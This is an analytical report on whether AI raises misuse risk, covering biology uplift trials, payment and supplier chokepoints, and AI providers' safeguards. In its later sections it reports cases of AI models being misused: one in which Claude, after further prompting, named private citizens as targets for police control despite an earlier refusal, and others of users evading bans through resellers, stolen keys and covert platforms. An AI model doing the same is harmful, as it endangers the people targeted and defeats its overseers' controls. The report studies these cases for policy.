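Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They argue that much of what makes a technical project succeed can be described in words, so a model can explain it. In dialogues with three models from 2024, they judged the guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly says AI can help users substitute for "previously tacit knowledge".

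These arguments are strongest for tacit knowledge that an expert could explain but rarely does, because a model that has read enough may be able to explain it instead. Physical skill takes practice even with a perfect explanation. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models told them, which leaves open whether a beginner could have done the work.

### Early studies on paper

The first well-known uplift studies in biology tested plans. In 2024 RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without the AI models of the time. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, and found small gains that could have been due to chance. These results are out of date because the models were far weaker than today's.

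Later studies of written work found much larger effects. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), compared with people who had only the internet. AISI had some protocols tested in a laboratory to check its scoring, but the 4.7 figure measures how well people wrote instructions.

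*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a similar gain on problems that people can solve at a computer. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer were about 4.2 times as high. Novices with AI failed to outperform those without it on only one test, which required long answers.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that real uplift means raising beginners' practical skills until they can do a complex task competently. It reports a pilot study of ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory, which is too small a group to support firm conclusions.

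The largest study of this kind took place between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete a set of benign tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. Everybody had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no teacher. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

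The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the answer (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty of the 77 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
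|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. Nearly everybody also overestimated the models. Many of the forecasters had probably seen that AI was already scoring better than most experts on biology tests. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

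But nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. The results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual rates were lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

AI did seem to help people make partial progress. On one task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four of the tasks, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all the tasks. It estimated an improvement of about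 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls this extra progress through the early steps a positive trend. That is reasonable, since somebody who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve. But the extra progress didn't lead more people to finish, and a physical project that stops halfway usually produces nothing usable.

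The results give some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Few beginners could do all the work even in a well-stocked laboratory, so inexperience is an obstacle. Yet more than half of the people without AI succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn more from watching a task than from reading about it.

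### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND suggests that the low completion rate is less clear evidence that practical skill held people back than it first seemed. For the reanalysis, published in November 2026 as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the AI group's conversations with the models and the notebooks people had kept in the laboratory.

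One task began with a choice of materials and method that people could work out entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 completed the task. Success at the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). The original analysis implied a rate of 21%, which made practical work seem like the main obstacle. It had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones.

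If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, wrong advice from the models was clearly part of the problem, and a beginner would struggle to notice it. The practical work was also an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 who made workable choices still failed.

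Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial. The older models also performed much worse on badly worded questions, which beginners tend to ask. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore find more uplift, at least where people had failed because of bad advice. The researchers could be inclined towards this conclusion because their organisations are interested in biological risk, but they checked it against the participants' notebooks.

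After learning the trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts predate the reanalysis and may be too low. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a new trial found that AI raised beginners' success from 5% to 25%. They evidently thought that other obstacles would remain. Their estimate also includes laboratory accidents, which AI for beginners might hardly affect, so the implied increase in deliberate outbreaks could be larger.

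### Stronger models and automated laboratories

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes a more worrying statement from AISI, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (tasks that involve handling physical samples) when they have access to a model. This is compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which a few people succeeded with AI and a few without it. To compare the two findings properly, we would need to know how many of AISI's novices succeeded and how many would have done so without a model.

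Newer tests suggest that models still find it hard to decide what to do after an experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. Each AI agent received the evidence available at the time and had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

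The scoring may be a little harsh, because it compares an agent's choice with what the laboratory decided, and a different experiment could sometimes have been just as good. Each agent also had only one try at each task. But the difficulty is plausible, because real results are messier than textbook examples. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A beginner who sees an odd result may not know which details to report to the model.

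Automated equipment could reduce the need for practical laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the machines. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock supplies, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The demonstrations covered a narrow range of experiments, and the researchers didn't test whether beginners could use the system to do dangerous work.

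Turner observes that someone who requests an experiment from a laboratory run by others doesn't have to supply the expertise that keeps it running. Other people have already put that expertise into the building, machines and software. This makes tacit knowledge a weaker barrier for the user, but the laboratory's operator can see what experiments users request.

### Trained scientists

The 2025 trial tested beginners, so it is least informative about people who already know how to work in a laboratory. AI might help these people more than it helps beginners, because they can recognise a bad answer, ask better follow-up questions and carry out good advice. It might also help them less, because they have less to gain from help with the basics.

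In September 2026, Anthropic published exercises in which biology and chemistry experts worked with an early version of its model Claude Mythos 5.1. The biology experts gave it a median usefulness rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it "saves expert meaningful time" and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. The chemists disagreed more. Two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The experts rated the plans they produced as largely feasible, but the exercises were done only on paper.

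In another exercise, five PhD biologists, each paired with a skilled AI user, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant diseases. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. With so few teams, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the exercise suggests that AI can greatly help trained scientists work outside their own field, at least with planning.

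Expertise still helped people catch the model's mistakes. The model tended to give optimistic plans and understate practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and some of its figures were guesses. People who knew how to question its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence, notes that this judgement depends mostly on the model's failures in exercises with people. Such exercises are valuable, but their results depend on which experts Anthropic recruited and how well those experts used the model. None took place in a laboratory, where a plan that experts consider feasible might still fail.

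All five biology cases in Anthropic's misuse report concerned working scientists whose research could serve medicine but might also support weapons development. Anthropic doesn't accuse them of intending harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries. In one case, an application for research funding described access to a high-security laboratory. In another, the researcher's group probably already had the biological samples it intended to study.

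In these two cases, Claude mostly helped with writing, planning and analysis. In one, it wrote the entire funding application in about an hour. In the other, Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to older, weaker models, and the company judged that they gave limited, mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. These scientists didn't need AI to teach them laboratory skills. If Claude sped up their research, it probably did so by saving time on reading, planning and writing, while the experiments took as long as before. This is an inference, because Anthropic couldn't observe the laboratory work.

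A trial could measure the effect on such teams directly, but METR expects it to be much harder to run than the trial with beginners. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and potentially dangerous work needs closer oversight. The trial with beginners cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about today's models.

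## Acting on payments, accounts and suppliers

A bank that refuses a transfer, or a supplier that refuses an order, can stop a harmful project without knowing whether AI helped to plan it. But blocking one step often just sends offenders to a substitute. A step is a good place to intervene if:

- offenders can't do without it;
- substitutes are few, and switching to one is slow or expensive;
- somebody can see the misuse;
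- somebody has the power to stop it, and a reason to use that power;
- stopping it costs lawful users little.

A phishing gang needs emails, but it can write them in many ways and does so where nobody is watching. It also needs an account to receive the money, which is harder to replace, and the bank that runs the account can see payments arrive and freeze them.

### The banks behind spam

The strongest precedent comes from email spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. They visited the advertised sites and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The spammers mostly earned commission from "affiliate programmes", businesses that ran the online shops, took card payments and arranged delivery. The researchers used their orders to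 identify the banks that collected the money.

| What the sellers needed | Share held by the largest providers | Substitutes | Replacing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar: almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 if bought in bulk |
| Web server | One company: over 10% | Thousands of companies | On demand, at low cost |
| Bank that takes card payments | Three banks: over 95% | Few willing banks | Days or weeks, plus fees |

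The 95% is a share of advertising, not of sales, because the researchers weighted each site by the amount of spam that promoted it. They also assumed that all the sites in a programme used the same bank. The orders they placed supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

A supplier isn't a good target just because many sellers use it. One registrar handled almost 40% of the web addresses, but a seller who lost an address could quickly buy another elsewhere. Levchenko and colleagues therefore measured the damage to a seller as the cost of a replacement plus the revenue lost while waiting for it. In an invented example, a programme that takes in $10,000 a day loses about $70 in sales if it goes ten minutes without a web address, and $100,000 if it goes ten days without a bank.

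The sellers also had trouble finding new banks. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study and saw many programmes change banks, but found only one bank they hadn't already seen.

The payment step met the other conditions too. Most Western customers paid through Visa or Mastercard, and both networks could fine a bank or expel it. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that customers' own banks refuse certain payments to the few banks that served spammers. Defenders would use test purchases to keep the list of those banks current, and they could update it faster than sellers could open new accounts.

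### What happened when brands complained

Card networks and brand owners soon put pressure on the sellers' banks instead. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and brand owners began to buy goods from suspect sites and report the sites to the card network, which identified the bank and told it to act or face a fine. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 programmes over two years, attempted 676 orders and compared the results with about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account named in a complaint was out of use 30 days later.

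The trade in pirated software largely collapsed after one large software maker began, in November 2011, to complain about every programme that sold pirated copies and to pursue each new account the sellers opened. A participant in a Russian-language forum for the trade soon wrote that all the programmes had closed, although two had kept their banks.

Online pharmacies proved tougher. The figures that McCoy and colleagues give for each type of seller show what happened after an account went out of use:

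| Next outcome | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order went through the same bank | 49 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Order went through a different bank | 66 | 25 | 18 | 8 |
| No further successful order | 26 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Complaints made pharmacies change banks, but the table doesn't show that complaints closed more pharmacies. Orders stopped after 13% of the pharmacy accounts that drew a complaint and 18% of those that didn't. For software the shares were 38% and 18%, but with so few accounts the difference could be due to chance. The software sellers' announcements are better evidence that the campaign against them worked.

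Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A seller that lost its account would probably forfeit this money, often more than $1 million, even if it found another bank. The test purchase that started the process cost a few tens of dollars. Some pharmacies also became so suspicious of test buyers that they turned away real customers. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.

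McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference between the two trades partly to the persistence of the complaints. If every new account soon brings a complaint, even a bank that specialises in risky customers has no reason to accept the seller. The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints covered less of it.

Several of the researchers had proposed acting on payments, so they were assessing their own idea. They also measured accounts and orders, not the amount of spam. A Latvian bank that served several software sellers failed at about the time the campaign began, which must have caused part of the disruption.

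Brand owners paid for the test purchases and banks paid for the extra checks. Lawful online pharmacies probably suffered too, since new card accounts became very hard for any online pharmacy to get. AI agents could now write the spam and build the shops, but banks would have no more reason than before to accept sellers who get them fined.

Cryptocurrency is a bigger change. In 2012, sellers who tried Bitcoin had little success because their customers wanted to pay by card. Today, investment scammers can talk their victims into using cryptocurrency, so card networks have much less power over them than over people who sell pills to strangers.

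### How long police action against attack sellers lasts

A "booter" is a service that lets customers flood a website or a rival gamer's home connection with traffic until it stops working, for $10 to $20 a month. This is called a denial-of-service attack. Police have repeatedly seized booters' web addresses and arrested their operators, and two groups of researchers have measured how many attacks followed. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) covers the years up to 2019, and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the larger police operations of 2022 and 2023.

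The last column of the table shows the percentage fall in attacks multiplied by how long it lasted. For example, a 30% fall lasting ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as stopping them all for three weeks.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a hacking forum closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| December 2017: sentencing linked to the booter vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
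| April 2018: police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| October 2018: sentencing of an author of Mirai (attack software), and other actions | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| December 2018: FBI seizes 15 addresses and arrests three people | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| December 2022: police seize 49 addresses and arrest seven people | 20–40% | at most about 6 weeks | at most 2.4 |
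| May 2023: police seize 13 more addresses | minimal | – | about 0 |

Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level and matched them to events. With this method, it is easy to attribute the effects of several events to just one. For example, the forum closed its booter section soon after police arrested vDOS's operators, and those arrests may have frightened off some customers.

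Still, the forum closure, which followed a phone call from an FBI agent to the forum's owner, had the longest effect in the table. Many booters had relied on the forum to find customers, and a replacement that appeared a few months later attracted only about 800 members. A booter's web address was much easier to replace. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a second study of the December 2018 operation, found that one seized booter, which it does not name, was back among the world's million most visited sites within three days under a new address.

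Customers also move to the booters that police miss. The 2018 operation closed two of the three largest, and as the market recovered, the third took about 60% of it. After the December 2022 seizures, more than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. They drew 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that the two major booters survived both waves of seizures. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank booters, so they had no obvious reason to understate the seizures' effect.

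AI agents could rebuild a seized site faster, but this would hardly matter because many already return within a day. Winning back customers takes longer, because they have to find the new address and trust that it isn't a police trap. British police have used that fear by setting up fake booters, and they also bought search adverts warning that booter attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues note that a few thousand pounds' worth of adverts stopped the growth in attacks on British targets for six months, though the effect faded soon after the adverts ended. Many booter customers are teenagers who don't realise they are breaking the law, so the same adverts would probably do little to deter professional extortionists.

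Acting on payments seems to have hurt at least one booter for longer. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analysed leaked records from vDOS, which earned over $597,000 in two years. Researchers had posed as customers to identify the PayPal accounts of about a dozen booters, and PayPal then seized the accounts. The news site PYMNTS reports that vDOS's revenue fell from more than $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted to just over $20,000 in its last full month. Only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. But vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators, and some of its lost customers may have gone to other booters.

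### Making banks pay for scams

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to a scammer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Previously the receiving bank usually owed nothing, although it was in a good position to notice problems with the scammer's account.

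Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that losses to these scams in the rule's first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. According to official figures from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), firms refunded 88% of the money lost. That figure appears to cover only scams that qualify under the rule, while Frontier's includes many that don't.

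The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, a smaller drop than in their value, and rose again in the spring and summer of 2025. When it announced the results, the PSR said the number of scams had fallen by nearly 35,000. It may have confused the new monthly level with the size of the fall, or it may have counted scams rather than payments, since one scam can involve several payments.

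Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement the rule caused, because it applied to all payment firms at once. Frontier's best evidence is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to their size. The five worst then cut their rates by 52 to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to do better in the next. But the gap was so large that the worst firms clearly had room to improve. The gap also fits the Golden Gate Institute's observation that the fastest attackers can pick the slowest defenders.

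The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and losses in both categories have grown. Reported losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and those involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges from about £59 million to £153 million. Most of the people Frontier interviewed thought scammers were changing tactics. If the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, its benefits roughly equal its costs:

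| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses already measured | +73 |
| Likely fall in losses that victims have not yet reported | +18 |
| Payment firms' extra spending on prevention, claims and administration | −44 to −56 |
| Rise in international scams | −39 |
| Total | −4 to +8 |

This assumption about displacement is pessimistic, although the table leaves out any scams that moved to cryptocurrency. Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is larger because scams would otherwise have kept growing, partly through AI. That is plausible, but the evaluation couldn't measure it. The regulator that introduced the rule also commissioned the evaluation.

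Payment firms bear most of the cost, and their customers face more delays and questions. Frontier found little evidence of serious harm to them, or that the promise of a refund had made people careless. One likely reason is that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. Many of the scams reach victims through social media and telephone companies, which don't have to contribute to the refunds.

AI probably weakens checks that rely on victims heeding a warning, because it makes scammers more persuasive. It should weaken checks on the receiving account less, because those don't depend on what the victim believes. If agents help a gang find more victims, the gang also needs more accounts or has to use each one more often, which gives banks more chances to notice. That is a good reason to make the receiving bank share the loss.

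### Identity checks and sanctions

Banks check the identity of anyone opening an account, partly to keep out people who would use it to receive stolen money. AI makes remote checks less reliable, because convincing images of documents and faces are now easy to produce. The identity check happens only once, but the bank can monitor the account for as long as it stays open. Much of the burden of stricter checks falls on honest customers, particularly people with few documents, who may be unable to open an account.

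British banks also compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account before they send a payment. This helps when a criminal has swapped the account number on a genuine invoice, but less when the victim knows the name on the account and trusts the person behind it. AI makes little difference to the comparison itself, because the banks use their own records.

Sanctions forbid a country's people and companies from doing business with named offenders. In October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed them on the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that they accused of running scam compounds. Amnesty International counted more scam compounds in Cambodia in April 2026 than a year earlier. This suggests that cutting off one large group was not enough to shrink the industry, though the count might have been even higher without the sanctions.

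Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges pay to check their customers against sanctions lists. Employees and business partners of a sanctioned company may lose money even if they did nothing wrong. AI agents don't make law-abiding exchanges more willing to accept a sanctioned group's money, and they can help investigators trace payments. Sanctions therefore seem fairly robust to AI, but they depend on governments identifying the right people and on other countries cooperating.

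### Limits on ransom payments

An extortion gang can't collect a ransom unless the victim agrees to pay, so governments can try to cut off the gang's income by banning payment. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying. Other businesses would have to tell the government before they paid.

A ban on ransom payments hurts victims. A hospital that can't buy back access to its files may have to cancel treatment while it rebuilds its systems. The argument for accepting this harm is that gangs will stop attacking hospitals if hospitals never pay. Gangs may then turn to companies that are still allowed to pay, as scammers in Britain seem to have turned to payments that the refund rule doesn't cover.

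AI agents weaken the deterrent by making attacks cheaper. In the earlier invented example, a paying victim is worth $50,000 and an attack costs $2,000 in skilled labour or $50 with agents. If a ban cuts the share of victims who pay from one in 20 to one in 100, average income per attack falls by four-fifths, from $2,500 to $500. A gang that relies on skilled labour now loses money and should stop, but one that uses agents still makes a profit and has no reason to stop.

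A payment ban also does nothing about spies, activists or others who don't want a ransom. It is best seen as a way to reduce extortionists' income, and governments would still need other measures to reduce break-ins.

### Suppliers of DNA and other goods

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. This can be a good chokepoint for projects that need made-to-order DNA, because the supplier sees both the order and the customer and can refuse to ship. Biologists with harmless projects lose some time when a supplier asks questions, but most orders raise no concern.

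Screening protects the public only as well as the least careful supplier does it. A company that screens has to pay expert reviewers and may lose impatient customers to a rival that doesn't. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove this disadvantage, which is a strong argument for having one. The campaign against pirated software worked for a similar reason, because it left sellers with hardly any banks they could use.

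A well-written account of a research project is weaker evidence that a customer is genuine now that AI can write one in minutes, so DNA suppliers have more reason to confirm facts directly with the customer's institution. Checking the DNA sequence doesn't depend on the customer's explanation, and AI may help suppliers judge unfamiliar sequences. Neither check does much to stop a trained scientist at a recognised laboratory who has a plausible reason for the order.

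The same reasoning applies to other specialised goods, such as those a self-described buyer for a Moscow design bureau sought with Claude's help. Checking customers works best for goods that few companies make and few people need. Checking everyone who buys ordinary electronic parts, which thousands of shops sell to millions of customers, would burden many lawful buyers and probably stop few offenders.

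The effect of DNA screening is much harder to measure than that of the British refund rule. Banks record tens of thousands of scam payments a month, so a fall of a fifth is easy to see. Attempts to misuse made-to-order DNA are so rare, as far as anyone knows, that years without an incident would be weak evidence that screening works. Suppliers can instead send one another harmless test orders and count how many are properly scrutinized, much as the brand owners used test purchases to find the spammers' banks.

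## Limits set by AI providers, and the case for aiming at the hard steps

An AI company is a supplier too, and like a company that makes DNA to order, it sees what its customers ask for and can turn them away. But deciding what to refuse is much harder for an AI company, because a DNA company sells one kind of product, while an AI company's customers want help with almost anything, including most of the routine steps of a fraud or an intrusion.

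Some people want AI companies to restrict their strongest models tightly. Others think most defences belong with banks, email providers and the organisations that offenders attack. A middle group values limits on models mainly because they give everyone else time to prepare.

### Refusals, classifiers, bans and trusted access

An AI company can train a model to refuse harmful requests. It can also add a classifier, a separate program that checks conversations and blocks certain topics even if the model would have answered. It can ban an account based on what the user has done over days or weeks, and it can limit some abilities to trusted users.

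These measures can work together. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's September report on misuse, a classifier blocked a request for help with a funding application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. The company's investigators followed up and found a platform that dozens of life scientists were using to covertly access AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic then banned the accounts behind the platform.

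A refusal has a narrower effect, because the user can still ask for something slightly different. The Russian-speaking operator who wrote scripts for the radio station in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead.

### Why routine requests are poor targets for refusal

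Most routine work in a harmful project looks like honest work. Anthropic calls the requests from the self-described buyer for a Moscow design bureau "individually mundane". On the fake dating apps, the instructions given to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service. No single conversation revealed that the users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

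Most people who make such requests are also honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people ask for a polite letter about an unpaid invoice, and 100 of them are fraudsters. A classifier that catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will block 90 fraudsters and about 10,000 honest people. Now suppose that 1,000 people ask for help with exploiting a software flaw, and 100 of them are criminals. The same classifier will block 90 criminals and 9 honest people. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but it blocks far fewer honest people for each criminal it catches when criminals make up a larger share of those asking.

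Blocking the letter also achieves less, since a fraudster can easily get one elsewhere.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the email will be used for marketing or phishing, and a model strict enough to prevent phishing would also be useless for a lot of lawful writing. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen email filters, browser warnings and other defences that operate where more of the attack is visible.

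This is a strong objection to refusing routine requests one at a time. It is weaker against bans, because an AI company can see patterns across accounts that don't show up in any single conversation. The person who made fake news for rural voters in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and the dating studio used many throwaway accounts. A company can investigate this behaviour without deciding whether a particular headline or flirtatious message is harmful.

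Refusals stop some people who are open about their aims. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian developing software to spy on people in Iran. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when each request looked harmless on its own. The company regards open malice as a sign that an offender isn't very sophisticated, so refusals probably work best against beginners.

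### What Anthropic's safeguards stopped

Anthropic's September report contains evidence for both sides. The table shows five of its cases.

| Case | What the safeguards did | What they didn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist studying a dangerous virus | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing |
| Extortionist seeking an unreleased Claude model | Every attempt to reach the model failed | Attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days |
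| Weapons developers in Yemen | Blocked many requests, before Anthropic banned the accounts | The group keeps a simulation toolkit that doesn't need Claude |
| Consultant building a surveillance system in Mali | A ban ended Claude's help with development | The system itself, which runs on local models |
| Covert platform for life scientists | Blocked the funding application, before Anthropic banned the accounts | The operator was back within days |

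The case in Mali shows most clearly that banning an account doesn't disable software already built with it. One subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the customer had the software and could run it without Claude.

A ban is more effective when the offender needs the model every day. The dating apps needed an AI to write each message, so a ban would interrupt the business until the studio found another model or another way in. An offender can keep using finished software, such as a phishing gang's fake login page, after a ban, so the AI company has to act while the offender is still writing the code.

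The scientist's case is the best evidence that classifiers can limit uplift, although Anthropic itself judged that the help was mostly clerical. The protection will weaken with time. The scientist first used Sonnet 4, then moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. As companies retire old models, the weakest model available becomes more capable, so its safeguards have to improve.

The biological classifier barely hindered the worrying research in the two cases that involved toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The same research could lead to painkillers or poisons, and a classifier can't determine which one the researcher intends. Anthropic concluded that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities.

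Blocking whole institutions would be a crude alternative. Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here and can't count the misuse it missed, but it does report failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

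### Stolen keys, resellers and open-weight models

Software that uses a commercial AI model sends a key, a secret code the AI company uses to identify which customer to bill. Thieves can sell a stolen key or use the model at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. The French-speaking hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys. One of the data extortionists used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

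Resellers sell access to AI models through stolen keys and fraudulent accounts. The funding application that Claude wrote in about an hour came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Resellers can also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to a model it falsely claimed was Claude, and stole its customers' login details.

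Stolen keys and resellers undermine bans, because a banned person can return under someone else's name. They shouldn't weaken classifiers in the same way, since a key stolen from an ordinary customer gives the thief only that customer's access. This may be one reason none of Anthropic's cyber cases involved its strongest models, even though offenders had plenty of stolen keys. It also means that approved users, who have more access, have to protect their accounts better than other customers.

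No company can ban anyone from using an open-weight model. Martin reports that Britain's NCSC partly attributes the falling cost of attacks to cheap open models. Those attacks rely on old weaknesses, so if a cheap model can find a forgotten password or an unpatched server, limits on the best models won't prevent them and may only change which model the attacker uses.

Some abilities of restricted models also reach other models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This is a normal technique when the original model's owner agrees, but Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes open-weight models, covertly distilled Claude through more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one pool of fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a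 model trained on its answers.

Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account calls for some caution. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were never generally available. This supports keeping the strongest models from the public, since withholding a model protects it from copying as well as from direct misuse, at least until other companies reach the same level on their own.

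### Who qualifies for trusted access

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) set out the principle behind trusted access: defenders in general should get advanced cyber abilities, but access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Anthropic has a similar scheme. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models block most cyber work because the skills that let a security team find a flaw also let a criminal exploit it.

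The table combines Anthropic's rules of October 2026 with OpenAI's guide to its programme and a later restricted model. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) and Anthropic's help pages describe the Anthropic rules.

| Level | Who can get it | What it is for |
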